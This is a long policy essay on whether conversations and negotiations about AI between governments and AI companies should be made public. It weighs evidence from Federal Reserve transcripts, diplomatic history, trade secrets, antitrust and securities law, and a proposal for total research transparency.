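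The regional presidents' greater attention to local unemployment suggests that publishing transcripts may lead speakers to address the audience that matters most to them, such as voters for a minister or shareholders for an executive. This could be good for democracy when ministers do it, but it would make executives sound even more like their company's advertising.

Conformity might matter less among people who have already taken a public position. Huang had publicly opposed new AI laws, and Amodei's warnings about AI were well known, so readers would have learned little about either man's views from a transcript of their reported exchange at the White House. Both might have said much the same if they had known they were being recorded. A guest who privately agreed with Amodei but sold products to Huang's customers would have had more to lose by speaking up.

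Finally, the Fed's members had no comparable alternative to the committee. They could set interest rates only through it, and although the Sunshine Act did not bind them, they followed rules close to it. People who talk about AI can choose another channel or not meet at all. The effects in the transcripts are therefore effects on people who kept talking on the record, and under an AI law many people might stop doing so before disclosure could make them more disciplined.

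All these studies of the Fed rest on a single change, and the most careful comparison follows 19 people under one chairman. A government could get more direct evidence by recording all its routine meetings with AI companies and randomly choosing in advance which transcripts to publish. If it told participants beforehand whether their transcript would be published, an independent researcher with access to all the recordings could compare the two groups of meetings by how many questions officials asked, how often anyone disagreed and how many meetings were cancelled.

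## Negotiating in public and in private

The members of the Fed's committee share a goal, and each benefits when the others have the same information. Two governments negotiating limits on AI, by contrast, may both want an agreement, but each would like the other to give up more, so each hides how much it would concede. Each delegation also answers to people at home, who want it to bargain hard and can't easily tell a sensible concession from a weak one.

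Publishing such talks would give new information to voters, opposition parties, companies and other governments, but not to the other delegation, which was in the room. Voters might punish the minister who made a concession, and another government might ask for the same concession a month later.

### Why an audience makes negotiators stubborn

In *Open-Door or Closed-Door* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage used game theory to work out when negotiating in public does damage. In the model, representatives, such as ministers, bargain on behalf of constituents and know more than they do about what the other side will accept. Constituents are also unsure whether their representative shares their aims or has private reasons to settle for less. Representatives care about both the result and what constituents think of them. Constituents can see the position each representative takes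 if the talks are open, but only the outcome if they are closed.

In a hypothetical example, voters think there is a 70% chance that their minister is loyal. The other side would accept tough terms half the time, and only the minister knows when. A loyal and sensible minister would demand tough terms when they would succeed and moderate terms otherwise, while a disloyal one would always ask for moderate terms. Voters who see a moderate demand therefore lower their estimate of the minister's loyalty to 54% (0.35 ÷ 0.65), and voters who see a tough demand raise theirs to 100%. This gives a loyal minister a reason to demand tough terms, in order to appear loyal, even when they will wreck the talks.

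Negotiating in private weakens this incentive because outsiders see only the outcome, which is weaker evidence about any one person. A moderate treaty may mean that the minister gave in early, or that both sides fought hard and then compromised. If the talks break down, either side may have caused it.

In this model, openness leads representatives to posture when they care a lot about their reputation relative to the deal and when constituents doubt their loyalty. But it also stops disloyal representatives from quietly settling for too little. Constituents should therefore prefer open negotiations if they fear betrayal more than a breakdown in talks.

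In a related model, *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the people being represented are unsure of their negotiator's skill at judging what an opponent wants, rather than the negotiator's loyalty. In the model, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when those people can watch, because they want to look more skilled than they are. This prediction is worrying for talks on AI, where many ministers are new to the subject and have little idea what the other government would accept.

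### A deal worth six

Suppose two governments are negotiating an AI agreement worth 6 to each delegation, and both must concede something to get it. A delegation loses 2 by being seen to concede if the public reads only the final text, and 8 if the public can follow the talks. The units are arbitrary, and nobody seems to have measured such losses in a real negotiation.

Now suppose the negotiators could instead strike a corrupt deal that is worth 3 to each of them but harms the public, such as an exemption from inspection for a company in which both hold shares. If they negotiate in private, nobody finds out, but if they negotiate in public, they are exposed and each loses 8.

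| | Closed talks | Open talks |
|---|---|---|
| Honest deal | 6 − 2 = 4 each, so they sign | 6 − 8 = −2 each, so they walk away |
| Corrupt deal | 3 each, so they sign | 3 − 8 = −5 each, so they drop it |

A delegation could also refuse to concede and hope that the other side concedes alone. If q is the chance that refusing ends the talks, refusing is worth 6(1 − q) on average. In closed talks, conceding is worth 4, so refusing is better only if q is below one third. In open talks, conceding is worth −2, so refusing is better even if it is certain to end the talks, which would be worth 0.

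Whether talks should be open or closed depends on whether the publics would lose more from corrupt deals or from missing honest ones. Say the honest deal is also worth 6 to each public, the corrupt deal is worth −12, and a share p of closed talks turns corrupt. Closed talks are then worth an average of 6(1 − p) − 12p, or 6 − 18p, to each public. Open talks produce neither deal and are worth 0, so closed talks are better if fewer than a third of them turn corrupt. If a corrupt deal is worth −54 to each public, the limit falls to a tenth.

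The answer also changes if the honest deal is worth more. If an agreement were worth 60 to each delegation, a delegation that conceded in public would still get 52, so it would hold firm only if the risk of wrecking the talks was below about 13%. Openness is therefore most dangerous to agreements that the negotiators value only modestly. An AI safety agreement could be one of these even if the public needs it badly, because the disaster it prevents might have happened long after the negotiators left office.

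Some evidence suggests that private bargaining produces deals at other people's expense. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* looks at disputes in the World Trade Organization, whose members are supposed to treat each other equally. When two countries settled a dispute privately, the country that had complained gained more trade than other members did. It had no such advantage when the dispute went to a public ruling.

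Leaders can also trade policy concessions for prestige. In a model by Malis and Smith (2021), a foreign power grants a leader a diplomatic visit in return for a policy concession, and the visit makes the leader look secure to rivals at home. Such exchanges are possible only when the talks are closed. The rivals see the visit but may never learn the size of the concession.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that people competing for a share used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. Making all messages public reduced the competition and led to more equal shares. Because the participants had no voters to impress, the experiment could detect the benefit of openness among negotiators but not any harm from negotiators playing to the public.

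### Philadelphia, 1787

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution agreed in their first week that nobody could publish or repeat what anyone said in the room. They largely kept to this rule for almost four months. James Madison's notes, the fullest record, came out in 1840, after every delegate had died.

Madison said in old age that the convention would never have produced a constitution if its debates had been public. Delegates who had taken a position in public would have felt bound to keep it, whereas in private they could change their minds, and several did. This fits Stasavage's model closely. But Madison was defending a major achievement of his own, and there is no way to test what a public convention would have produced.

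The convention also made the kind of harmful deal described in the second row of the table. Delegates from the Deep South wanted to keep importing enslaved people, and New England's delegates wanted Congress to be able to regulate shipping by a simple majority. Each group got what it wanted, and the deal harmed enslaved people, who had no delegate and no vote. Madison noted that the two groups had reached an understanding on the two subjects.

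Publicity probably would not have stopped the bargain that protected the slave trade until 1808, because exposure deters a deal only if the audience objects to it. The states ratified the Constitution even though the clause was in the published text and Luther Martin, a delegate who opposed the Constitution, had told Maryland's legislature how the bargain came about.

Newspapers printed the full text of the US Constitution within days of the convention, and each state could reject it. The private talks were easier to justify because nothing took effect until people outside the room had read the result and voted on it. An understanding between two presidents on AI may not need such a vote.

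### Wilson's open covenants

In January 1918 President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". The Bolsheviks had just published the secret treaties in which Russia and its allies divided up enemy territory, and Wilson wanted to end such treaties. Within weeks he explained privately that he had meant to rule out secret agreements, not confidential discussions.

At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Woodrow Wilson settled most of the important questions in a small room with the leaders of Britain, France and Italy. They had begun in a larger council, but its discussions kept leaking to the press. For the first few weeks, the four men had no secretary to take official minutes.

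Wilson went public once, with bad results. Italy wanted the port of Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia. In April Wilson published a statement that appealed directly to the Italian people, bypassing their prime minister, Vittorio Orlando. The next day Orlando left for Rome, where crowds cheered him and parliament backed him overwhelmingly. He returned to the talks two weeks later with the dispute no closer to a solution.

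Even Wilson, a sincere advocate of openness, found it hard to negotiate in public at the Paris Peace Conference, and both sides postured in the Fiume affair. But the conference doesn't show that closed talks work better overall. The US Senate, which had taken no part in the private bargaining, rejected the treaty, partly because Wilson would not soften its commitment to defend other countries.

Wilson's narrower aim of "open covenants" became a rule of international law, but his call for them to be "openly arrived at" did not. The League of Nations required its members to register their treaties for publication, and the United Nations Charter still does. A state can't rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body.

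### The EU's trade proposals

The European Union conducted its talks with the United States on a transatlantic trade agreement partly in public. In January 2015, under pressure from campaigners and the European Ombudsman, the European Commission published eight of the legal texts it was proposing, and it later published more. It withheld its tariff offers, the American proposals, and the joint drafts that showed where the two sides stood.

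The talks stopped after Trump's election in 2016. Openness may have helped opponents to organise, but they had been organising well before 2015, and the change of president is enough to explain why the talks stopped. Greenpeace had also leaked many of the joint drafts in May 2016. The Commission later published its opening proposals to New Zealand as well, and the two sides signed an agreement in 2023.

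A government can show its public what it is asking for and still get a deal. Publishing an opening proposal reveals no concessions, because it is the firmest position a negotiator takes. The EU's experience is therefore not evidence of what would happen if a government published the later sessions, in which its negotiators made concessions.

Publication may not have increased trust much either. De Fine Licht and Naurin pointed out that researchers had studied how openness affects observers much less than how it affects the people being watched, although people usually assume that it improves observers' attitudes.

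### The leaked cables

In November 2010 WikiLeaks and several newspapers began publishing some 250,000 cables that American diplomats had sent home. This was an unplanned test of what happens when private diplomacy becomes public. Ecuador expelled the American ambassador over one cable, and diplomats lost their posts or contacts over others. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, expected the consequences for American foreign policy to be "fairly modest", reasoning that other governments deal with the United States because it is in their interest, not because it keeps secrets.

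That has held up fairly well, at least for relations between governments, but it is less comforting for individuals. In 2011 the complete set appeared without redactions, which exposed people who had spoken to American embassies in confidence. No one can count the conversations that diplomats and their contacts decided not to have afterwards.

One cable shows why the public might want such records. Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, had let the United States bomb suspected terrorists in his country and pretended his own forces were doing it. "We'll continue saying the bombs are ours, not yours," he told an American general. The two governments had privately agreed to deceive Yemen's citizens, and no published text would have revealed it.

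The leaked cables are weak evidence of how negotiators would behave under a standing duty to publish. The people who wrote them expected secrecy and wrote frankly, and negotiators would say different things if they knew they had to publish them.

### Hypocrisy and the common good

The political theorist Jon Elster argued in the 1990s that an audience can also make negotiators better, through what he called the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A speaker in public can't easily say "give us this because we want it", and threats sound ugly, so the speaker has to appeal to the common interest. They must then apply the same principle when it is inconvenient, or lose credibility. They may also have to accept a bit less than they want, because a principle that matches their own interest exactly will fool nobody. As a result, even insincere people can end up proposing fairer terms.

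Elster's comparison of the Philadelphia convention with the French constituent assembly of 1789 to 1791 supports both sides of the debate. The French assembly met in Paris before noisy public galleries. Elster thought that this publicity discouraged open bargaining but also encouraged grandstanding, and that some delegates feared the crowd. Delegates in Philadelphia bargained more, though they argued better when they did argue.

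Daniel Naurin tested Elster's claim on business lobbyists, who should have the most self-interest to hide. Naurin interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm about how they would act in different scenarios, and analysed lobbying letters that had been confidential. If Elster was right, lobbyists should have been franker about profit in the letters than in public.

Naurin (2007) contrasted the theory with the opposite warning from negotiation scholars, that transparency damages problem-solving and pushes groups further apart. Publicity mattered less than the theory predicts. Even in private, lobbyists had to adapt to what officials expected to hear, and officials who must later justify a decision need reasons beyond a company's profits.

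This evidence is useful for AI policy because it concerns companies lobbying governments. It suggests that publishing an AI company's letters or remarks would do little to improve its arguments, since executives already talk about safety and national interest in private. Publication might still help outsiders check those arguments. An official may not know that a claim about a model is false, whereas a rival company or a researcher might. However, letters are prepared documents, and lobbyists may be much blunter in conversation.

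Philosophers and political theorists still disagree about how much of a negotiation should be public. *Secret Government* argues that legislators should deliberate behind closed doors. Pitseys, in *Por que o ideal deliberativo justifica a publicidade*, defended publicity, drawing on Belgium's talks on state reform in 2010 and 2011. Pitseys accepted that publicity can encourage crowd-pleasing, conformity and bargaining, but argued that nobody can show these harms to be worse than those of secrecy. Belgium went 541 days without a full government while its parties talked, largely in private, so private talks do not guarantee a quick deal.

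### Washington and Beijing

AI talks between the United States and China have most of the features that make publication risky. Each government tells its people that it must win, and neither wants to look weak. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The public knows about these conversations from readouts that differ from each other.

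Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit in May and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. The White House also reported that the two presidents had agreed on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes, but the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted that Chinese statements affirmed neither point.

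In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government then published its own version, which called the technology AI throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical.

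That difference is harmless, but the one that followed the November meeting in Shenzhen may matter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the agreement first to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation". An AI system that picks targets within an operation already under way would violate the first version but perhaps not the last.

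Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. It is therefore unclear whether the two leaders agreed on a precise rule or Bessent made a general remark by Xi sound more precise. In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese accounts of a meeting between Biden and Xi both said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

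A transcript would resolve the question, but an American law can't require China to publish anything, and if the United States published Xi's words without his consent, he would probably stop saying anything of interest. A short agreed text would also resolve it, without either president having to reveal what he had first asked for or what he gave up.

American law already goes some way towards this. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding agreements with other governments to Congress, as well as binding ones, and publish many of them. The duty covers written documents and has exceptions for defence and intelligence, so a spoken understanding about military AI could easily fall outside it. Extending it to cover such understandings would be a much smaller step than requiring disclosure of conversations, and would probably be more useful here.

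Messages sent through the incident channel have to stay private, at least at first, because a government will hesitate to admit that it has lost control of a model if the admission will be in the newspapers the same day. But the rules for using the channel should be published. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz had noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify.

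The Cold War hotline worked better in this respect. When the United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963, they published an agreement that specified even the route of the telegraph line, but they kept the messages secret. An AI company that discovered a dangerous incident today would have no public rule for judging whether it was serious enough for its government to warn the other side.

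Secrecy is also riskier when governments negotiate over several subjects at once. Trump and Xi discussed trade as well as AI, and Bessent spoke about chip controls in the same interview as the military agreement. A government could loosen chip controls in exchange for purchases of farm goods, and each side could describe its half as a separate success. Nothing in the accounts of Shenzhen shows that this happened. If it did, publishing the AI agreement alone would not reveal it, so a law would also have to require governments to publish any linked commitments.

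### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes the G20 will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Governments and the public should be informed of the risks, and developers should be open about what they know. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good ends.

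In September 2026 the G20's members endorsed *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is about productivity and growth. All of them, including the United States and China, backed an American approach that prefers existing regulators to new ones, although TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that major differences over oversight and safety remained. Anyone can read the agreement, but it does not show which governments would have accepted stronger rules. A citizen who wanted such rules would need to know that to put pressure on the right government.

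Britain could give that citizen more information without making the negotiations public. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, plans to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. The EU similarly publishes its own proposals. If other G20 members did the same, the public could compare each government's opening position with the final text and see roughly which governments had changed position, though not why or in exchange for what. Governments that wanted a weak agreement might prefer not to publish, which would also be informative.

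Burnham also had the institute publish its letter briefing him on the risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham gave up some bargaining advantage by releasing the letter, because it shows other governments how worried he is. But he wants to persuade them of the danger, so publishing the letter helps him more than keeping it private would.

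Two days before the announcement, Burnham held calls with Amodei and Hassabis. According to the official account, he pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. The account leaves out their answers and includes only his view, formed through talks with the institute and the heads of AI companies, that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement.

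The case for closed talks between governments does not fit these calls well. Burnham was, by his own account, asking for information, and he had no concession to hide from British voters. If either executive described evidence that AI was close to improving itself, the compact's second principle would seem to require the company to tell the public. If either asked for something in return for cooperating, the call became a negotiation between a government and a company it may have to regulate. That is closer to the corrupt deal in the table than to a treaty, and voters have more reason to want to read it.

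## Company secrets, competition and investors

Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research. A full answer would have interested their competitors at least as much as British voters. An executive who tells a prime minister that AI may soon improve itself will have to explain why, and the explanation may include a training method that took the company a year to develop. Such talks can also touch on release dates, prices and security weaknesses.

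| What an executive might mention | Who else could use it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that worked, or one that failed | Other developers, at home and abroad | Months to a few years |
| A model's release date | Competitors planning their own launches, and investors | Until the release |
| The terms of a computing contract | Competitors, and suppliers in their next negotiation | Until the contract ends, or longer |
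| A discount for a large customer | Competitors and other customers | Until the next round of contracts |
| A security weakness | Hackers and foreign spies | Until the company fixes it |

The times are rough judgements because nobody seems to have measured how quickly such information loses its value. The table includes failed methods because a competitor who hears about a failure can avoid paying to repeat it.

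### Trade secrets and forced publication

US law protects information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it, and the protection can last indefinitely. But the protection applies only against people who obtain or use the secret improperly, so a competitor who discovers the same method independently is free to use it.

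Even improper use of a company's secrets is hard to prove. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken. A California judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information (Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). OpenAI has since accused a former employee of giving Apple files about an unreleased AI product (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). If even some of these allegations are true, AI companies already sometimes lose secrets when people change jobs.

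Forced publication would do more damage, because information that everybody can read loses its legal protection as a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay if it discloses them after promising not to. The case concerned safety data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court found no such claim for data that Monsanto submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, because the company knew the terms when it asked for permission to sell its products.

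A disclosure law could rely on the same reasoning by telling executives, before they meet an official, that the government will publish the conversation, but this warning might not be enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. The court did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes was a fair exchange for the secrets. A private meeting with a president looks more like a favour than the right to sell a lawful product does, but no court seems to have considered the comparison.

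xAI is testing a milder duty. It has challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data they train on. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block the law and that California has asked the appeals court to uphold the refusal. A win for California would help advocates of conversation disclosure only a little, since a summary gives away much less than a transcript.

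### A plan to give up the secrets

Most disclosure laws exempt trade secrets, but Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project would make companies disclose most of theirs. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and each checks that the other complies. The group's preferred way of checking is total research transparency.

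Under that scheme, companies would do their research in special data centres watched by American and Chinese monitors. Code, experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a database, and anyone could request material from it. Whatever left a data centre would also appear in a public archive. Outsiders could buy computing time in the data centres and run experiments on unfinished models, as the company's own researchers do.

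The models' weights and much of the training data would stay inside the centre. To make the weights hard to steal, the centre would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, copying two terabytes of weights would take more than three weeks, even if nobody else used the connection.

The group compares this with three alternatives.

| Option | What leaves the research centre | Algorithmic knowledge that leaks | Can the public examine the safety case? |
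|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, immediately | About 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, perhaps redacted; researchers, who come and go; weights, sent to secure centres that run the models | About 47% | Depends on the redactions |
| Algorithmic security | Only the weights, while researchers and auditors stay on site | About 14% | No |
| Shut it all down | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | No estimate | No new models to examine |

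The group calls the percentages very rough guesses and says it lacks expertise in security. The first figure is not higher probably because some progress comes from better training data, which would stay inside the company. Filtering reduces the loss by only 20 percentage points because researchers can remember ideas after they leave work. If that is right, a government that chose filtering would give up much of the public scrutiny, and almost half the secrets would still leak.

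The group's most original argument is that sharing removes one reason for companies to race. It sees better algorithms as a company's main advantage over its competitors, so each company hurries to find them. For example, today's models reason in readable text, which many researchers think helps safety, but a company might gain by developing a model that reasons in a form nobody can read. If competitors could copy the method at once, the company would have taken the risk for no lasting advantage. The argument is persuasive for algorithms, but companies would still compete for chips, data and customers, and the plan also relies on direct limits on research.

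Publication would also let independent experts correct companies on questions in which they have a stake, and make it harder to train a model to serve someone's hidden agenda. The group says the main drawback is that more algorithms would leak to covert projects. It also expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to object. It concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad, such as tests of how their models misbehave, because they could not hide the results.

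### Cotra, Krier and what carries over to conversations

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the proposal "sounds really nice". She had just run a study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. METR had to justify in advance every piece of information it wanted to publish, so it could ask about known dangers but was unlikely to discover unknown ones. Lawyers and press staff reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. A friend compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

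Cotra also called total research transparency "a very tall order". Governments would have to force very powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. Her job is to develop that system, which gives some weight to her view that it is second best.

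Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, objected that forced disclosure would weaken property rights and discourage companies from inventing new algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts the prediction but calls it "a feature, not a bug". It favors fewer new algorithms, because nobody can undo a discovery and discoveries are hard to keep from covert projects.

That answer works only for people who already want AI to slow down. It also overlooks that a company could lose its reward for inventing better safety methods, which the planners presumably do want. Not everyone in the industry shares Krier's view. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying he loved the plan's push for more transparency and wider access, though he didn't agree with everything in it.

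Under the plan, Altman would have to publish OpenAI's training code but could still call Trump in private. Of the arguments for disclosure, the need to check on government applies best to such calls. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* points out that the executive branch can now block a model with export controls, and that the public can't see how it decided or whether the model was more dangerous than its competitors. Research records could show how dangerous the model was, but the public would need a record of what officials said to each other and to the company to find out how they reached the decision.

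The argument that mandatory sharing would discourage racing hardly applies to conversations, because companies lose their reason to race only if they have to share nearly everything, and transcripts would reveal only scattered remarks. A company whose chief executive often met officials would lose more secrets than one that avoided them, and foreign developers could read the transcripts while publishing nothing. Outside experts would also find less to check in a transcript than in research results, and executives would be more tempted to put on a show of safety, since they can change what they say more easily than researchers can change their results.

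### The price of Danish concrete

Sharing information can also harm customers by making it easier for companies to avoid competing. In October 1993 Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish what individual firms really charged for ready-mixed concrete. The firms had public list prices but gave most customers large secret discounts. The council hoped builders would use the figures to shop around and push prices down.

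*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) showed that the opposite happened. The council collected invoices for two standard grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions. About once a quarter, it published each site's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices, usually three months late. Between January and October 1994, average prices for the two grades rose by 19%, while consumer prices rose by 1.9%.

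The change was clearest around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city. The council released the first figures on 8 April 1994, and prices there rose by 20–25% between April and July. Firms' prices had differed from the local average by up to 30%, but by the end of the study the biggest discounts had disappeared and prices were within about 2–4% of the average.

The usual explanation is that high prices are hard to sustain when firms can undercut each other in secret. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a quarter while both charge a high price. One of them can earn 18 by secretly undercutting the other, but once the other notices, it cuts its price too and both earn 4 from then on. If each firm values the next quarter's money at 90% of this quarter's, keeping the price high is worth 100 in total. Undercutting is worth

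180 − 140 × 0.9ᵏ

where k is the number of quarters before the other firm notices. If it takes eight quarters, undercutting is worth about 120, so the firm undercuts. If it takes one quarter, undercutting is worth only 54, so the firm keeps its price high. Neither firm has to make an agreement or even speak to the other. Publication helps them simply by shortening k.

Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could have caused the rise instead. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. The industry used only about 41% of its capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, so a shortage was unlikely. Wages barely changed, and the price of cement fell.

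The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The council would not release its earlier data, and the economists had no prices from regions where it published nothing. Still, the timing and the disappearance of the discounts make their explanation by far the most likely. The council stopped publishing in December 1996, after noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

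Publishing prices does not always have this effect. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2019) found that when Chile put petrol prices online, stations' margins rose by 9% on average. Margins rose least, and sometimes fell, where drivers searched most for cheap petrol. In *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices*, Ater and Rigbi found that Israeli supermarket prices fell by 4–5% after the government made chains publish them. As Luco argues, the result depends on whether customers or competitors make more use of the information.

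Competitors would probably make more use of executives' transcripts than customers would. Ordinary customers can already see what a chatbot subscription costs and would not read a transcript to find out what discount a bank received, but a few large sellers would read every line. Even so, transcripts are likely to do less harm than the published Danish concrete prices did. Concrete is the same everywhere and new firms rarely enter the business, while AI models differ and change every few months, which makes it harder for sellers to keep an unspoken agreement on price. A law should still remove current prices and discounts before publication. A three-month delay would not be enough, since the Danish prices were about that old.

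### Talks about slowing down

Antitrust law already restricts what the heads of competing companies can say to each other. The US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or divide up customers regardless of any benefits, and judge most other agreements by their effects. Exchanging information can also be illegal. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, what they had last charged particular customers. The Supreme Court held that this broke the law because it tended to stabilise prices.

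This creates a problem for executives who think AI is moving too fast. If the heads of two frontier AI companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, they would be agreeing to offer customers less than they could. They might say they did it for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had chosen competition, and that competitors could not justify restricting it by claiming it was harmful.

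European authorities also treat agreements about technology as cartels. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Unlike a company delaying a dangerous model, the carmakers were holding back an improvement that would have protected the public. But the case shows that competitors can break the law by agreeing on how fast to develop a technology, even if they never discuss price.

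Executives can still usually share warnings about security threats and methods for testing models, as long as they don't use these to limit each other's sales. American law also protects competitors who jointly lobby the government, so Amodei and Altman could ask Congress to order a slowdown, but they could not agree to start one while they waited. A conversation about lobbying for a slowdown could easily turn to agreeing on one, so executives who fear a lawsuit may avoid both subjects.

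The September White House pledge looks fairly safe in this respect, because audits and board committees don't limit what a company sells or charges. If the pledge had set such limits, Trump's presence would not have protected it, since courts have long held that an official's informal approval is no defence.

A full record would ease the antitrust problem somewhat. Executives would be more reluctant to move from discussing safety to discussing prices if they knew an antitrust agency would read the transcript, and an honest company could use it to show what the two sides had agreed. But publicity doesn't make an illegal agreement legal, and it can even help companies make one. In a 2004 call with investors, the head of Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupons, described in detail how the company would end a price war if its only competitor did the same. The Federal Trade Commission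 treated this as an invitation to collude. Executives could send competitors the same kind of message in a published conversation with a president.

The Defense Production Act comes closest to a solution. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under a government-approved voluntary agreement. In return, officials must make a full transcript of the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement and send it to the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission. The public can inspect whatever is not exempt. The Energy Department's private meetings this year show how much officials can keep from the public, but the agencies still get the transcript. The Act exists for national defence, so using it for a general slowdown would go beyond its usual purpose. Congress could offer frontier AI companies the same bargain in a new law, which would give them a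 reason to want a transcript.

### What investors would learn

Listed companies also generally cannot tell some investors important news before others. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") because executives had been giving favoured analysts early hints about profits. If a senior official of a listed company deliberately gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must tell the public at the same time. If the official discloses it by accident, the company generally has about a day to publish it. The rule does not apply when the listener has agreed to keep the information confidential.

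Regulation FD does not cover what an executive tells a government official acting in an official capacity. Huang can privately tell the president about a huge order for Nvidia's chips, for example, but not a fund manager. It is less clear whether he can mention the order to other guests at a White House lunch, because some of them may own shares and trade on the news. Other laws forbid officials to trade on what they learn at work, but outsiders can't easily detect such trading if they don't know what was said.

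Immediate transcripts would give every investor the same information, which is the aim of Regulation FD. They would also reveal plans that might never happen. When AMD and OpenAI announced a large chip deal on 6 October 2025, AMD's shares rose by about 24% in a day. If a transcript had revealed the talks earlier and investors had given the deal a 30% chance, the shares might have risen by about 7%, then fallen back if the talks failed. AMD's other customers and suppliers could also have used the news to bargain with it.

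The Supreme Court used similar arithmetic in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which concerned a company that had denied being in merger talks. It held that the importance of an uncertain event to investors depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. A company can often stay silent about such talks if it doesn't mislead anyone. It would lose that choice for anything its chief executive mentioned to an official if a law required transcripts to be published immediately.

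Executives would respond by speaking to officials as carefully as they speak to investors. A casual remark that the next model will be ready by spring could lead to a lawsuit if the model came out in autumn, so lawyers would want to approve the wording beforehand, and officials would get less useful answers. The government could prevent some of the damage by releasing transcripts when markets are closed, but to prevent the rest it would have to wait until a deal was signed or abandoned.

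### Musk v. OpenAI

A court has already made AI executives reveal many of their private conversations. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business behind his back. During the three-week trial in Oakland, California, the court heard more than 20 witnesses and received hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. An advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

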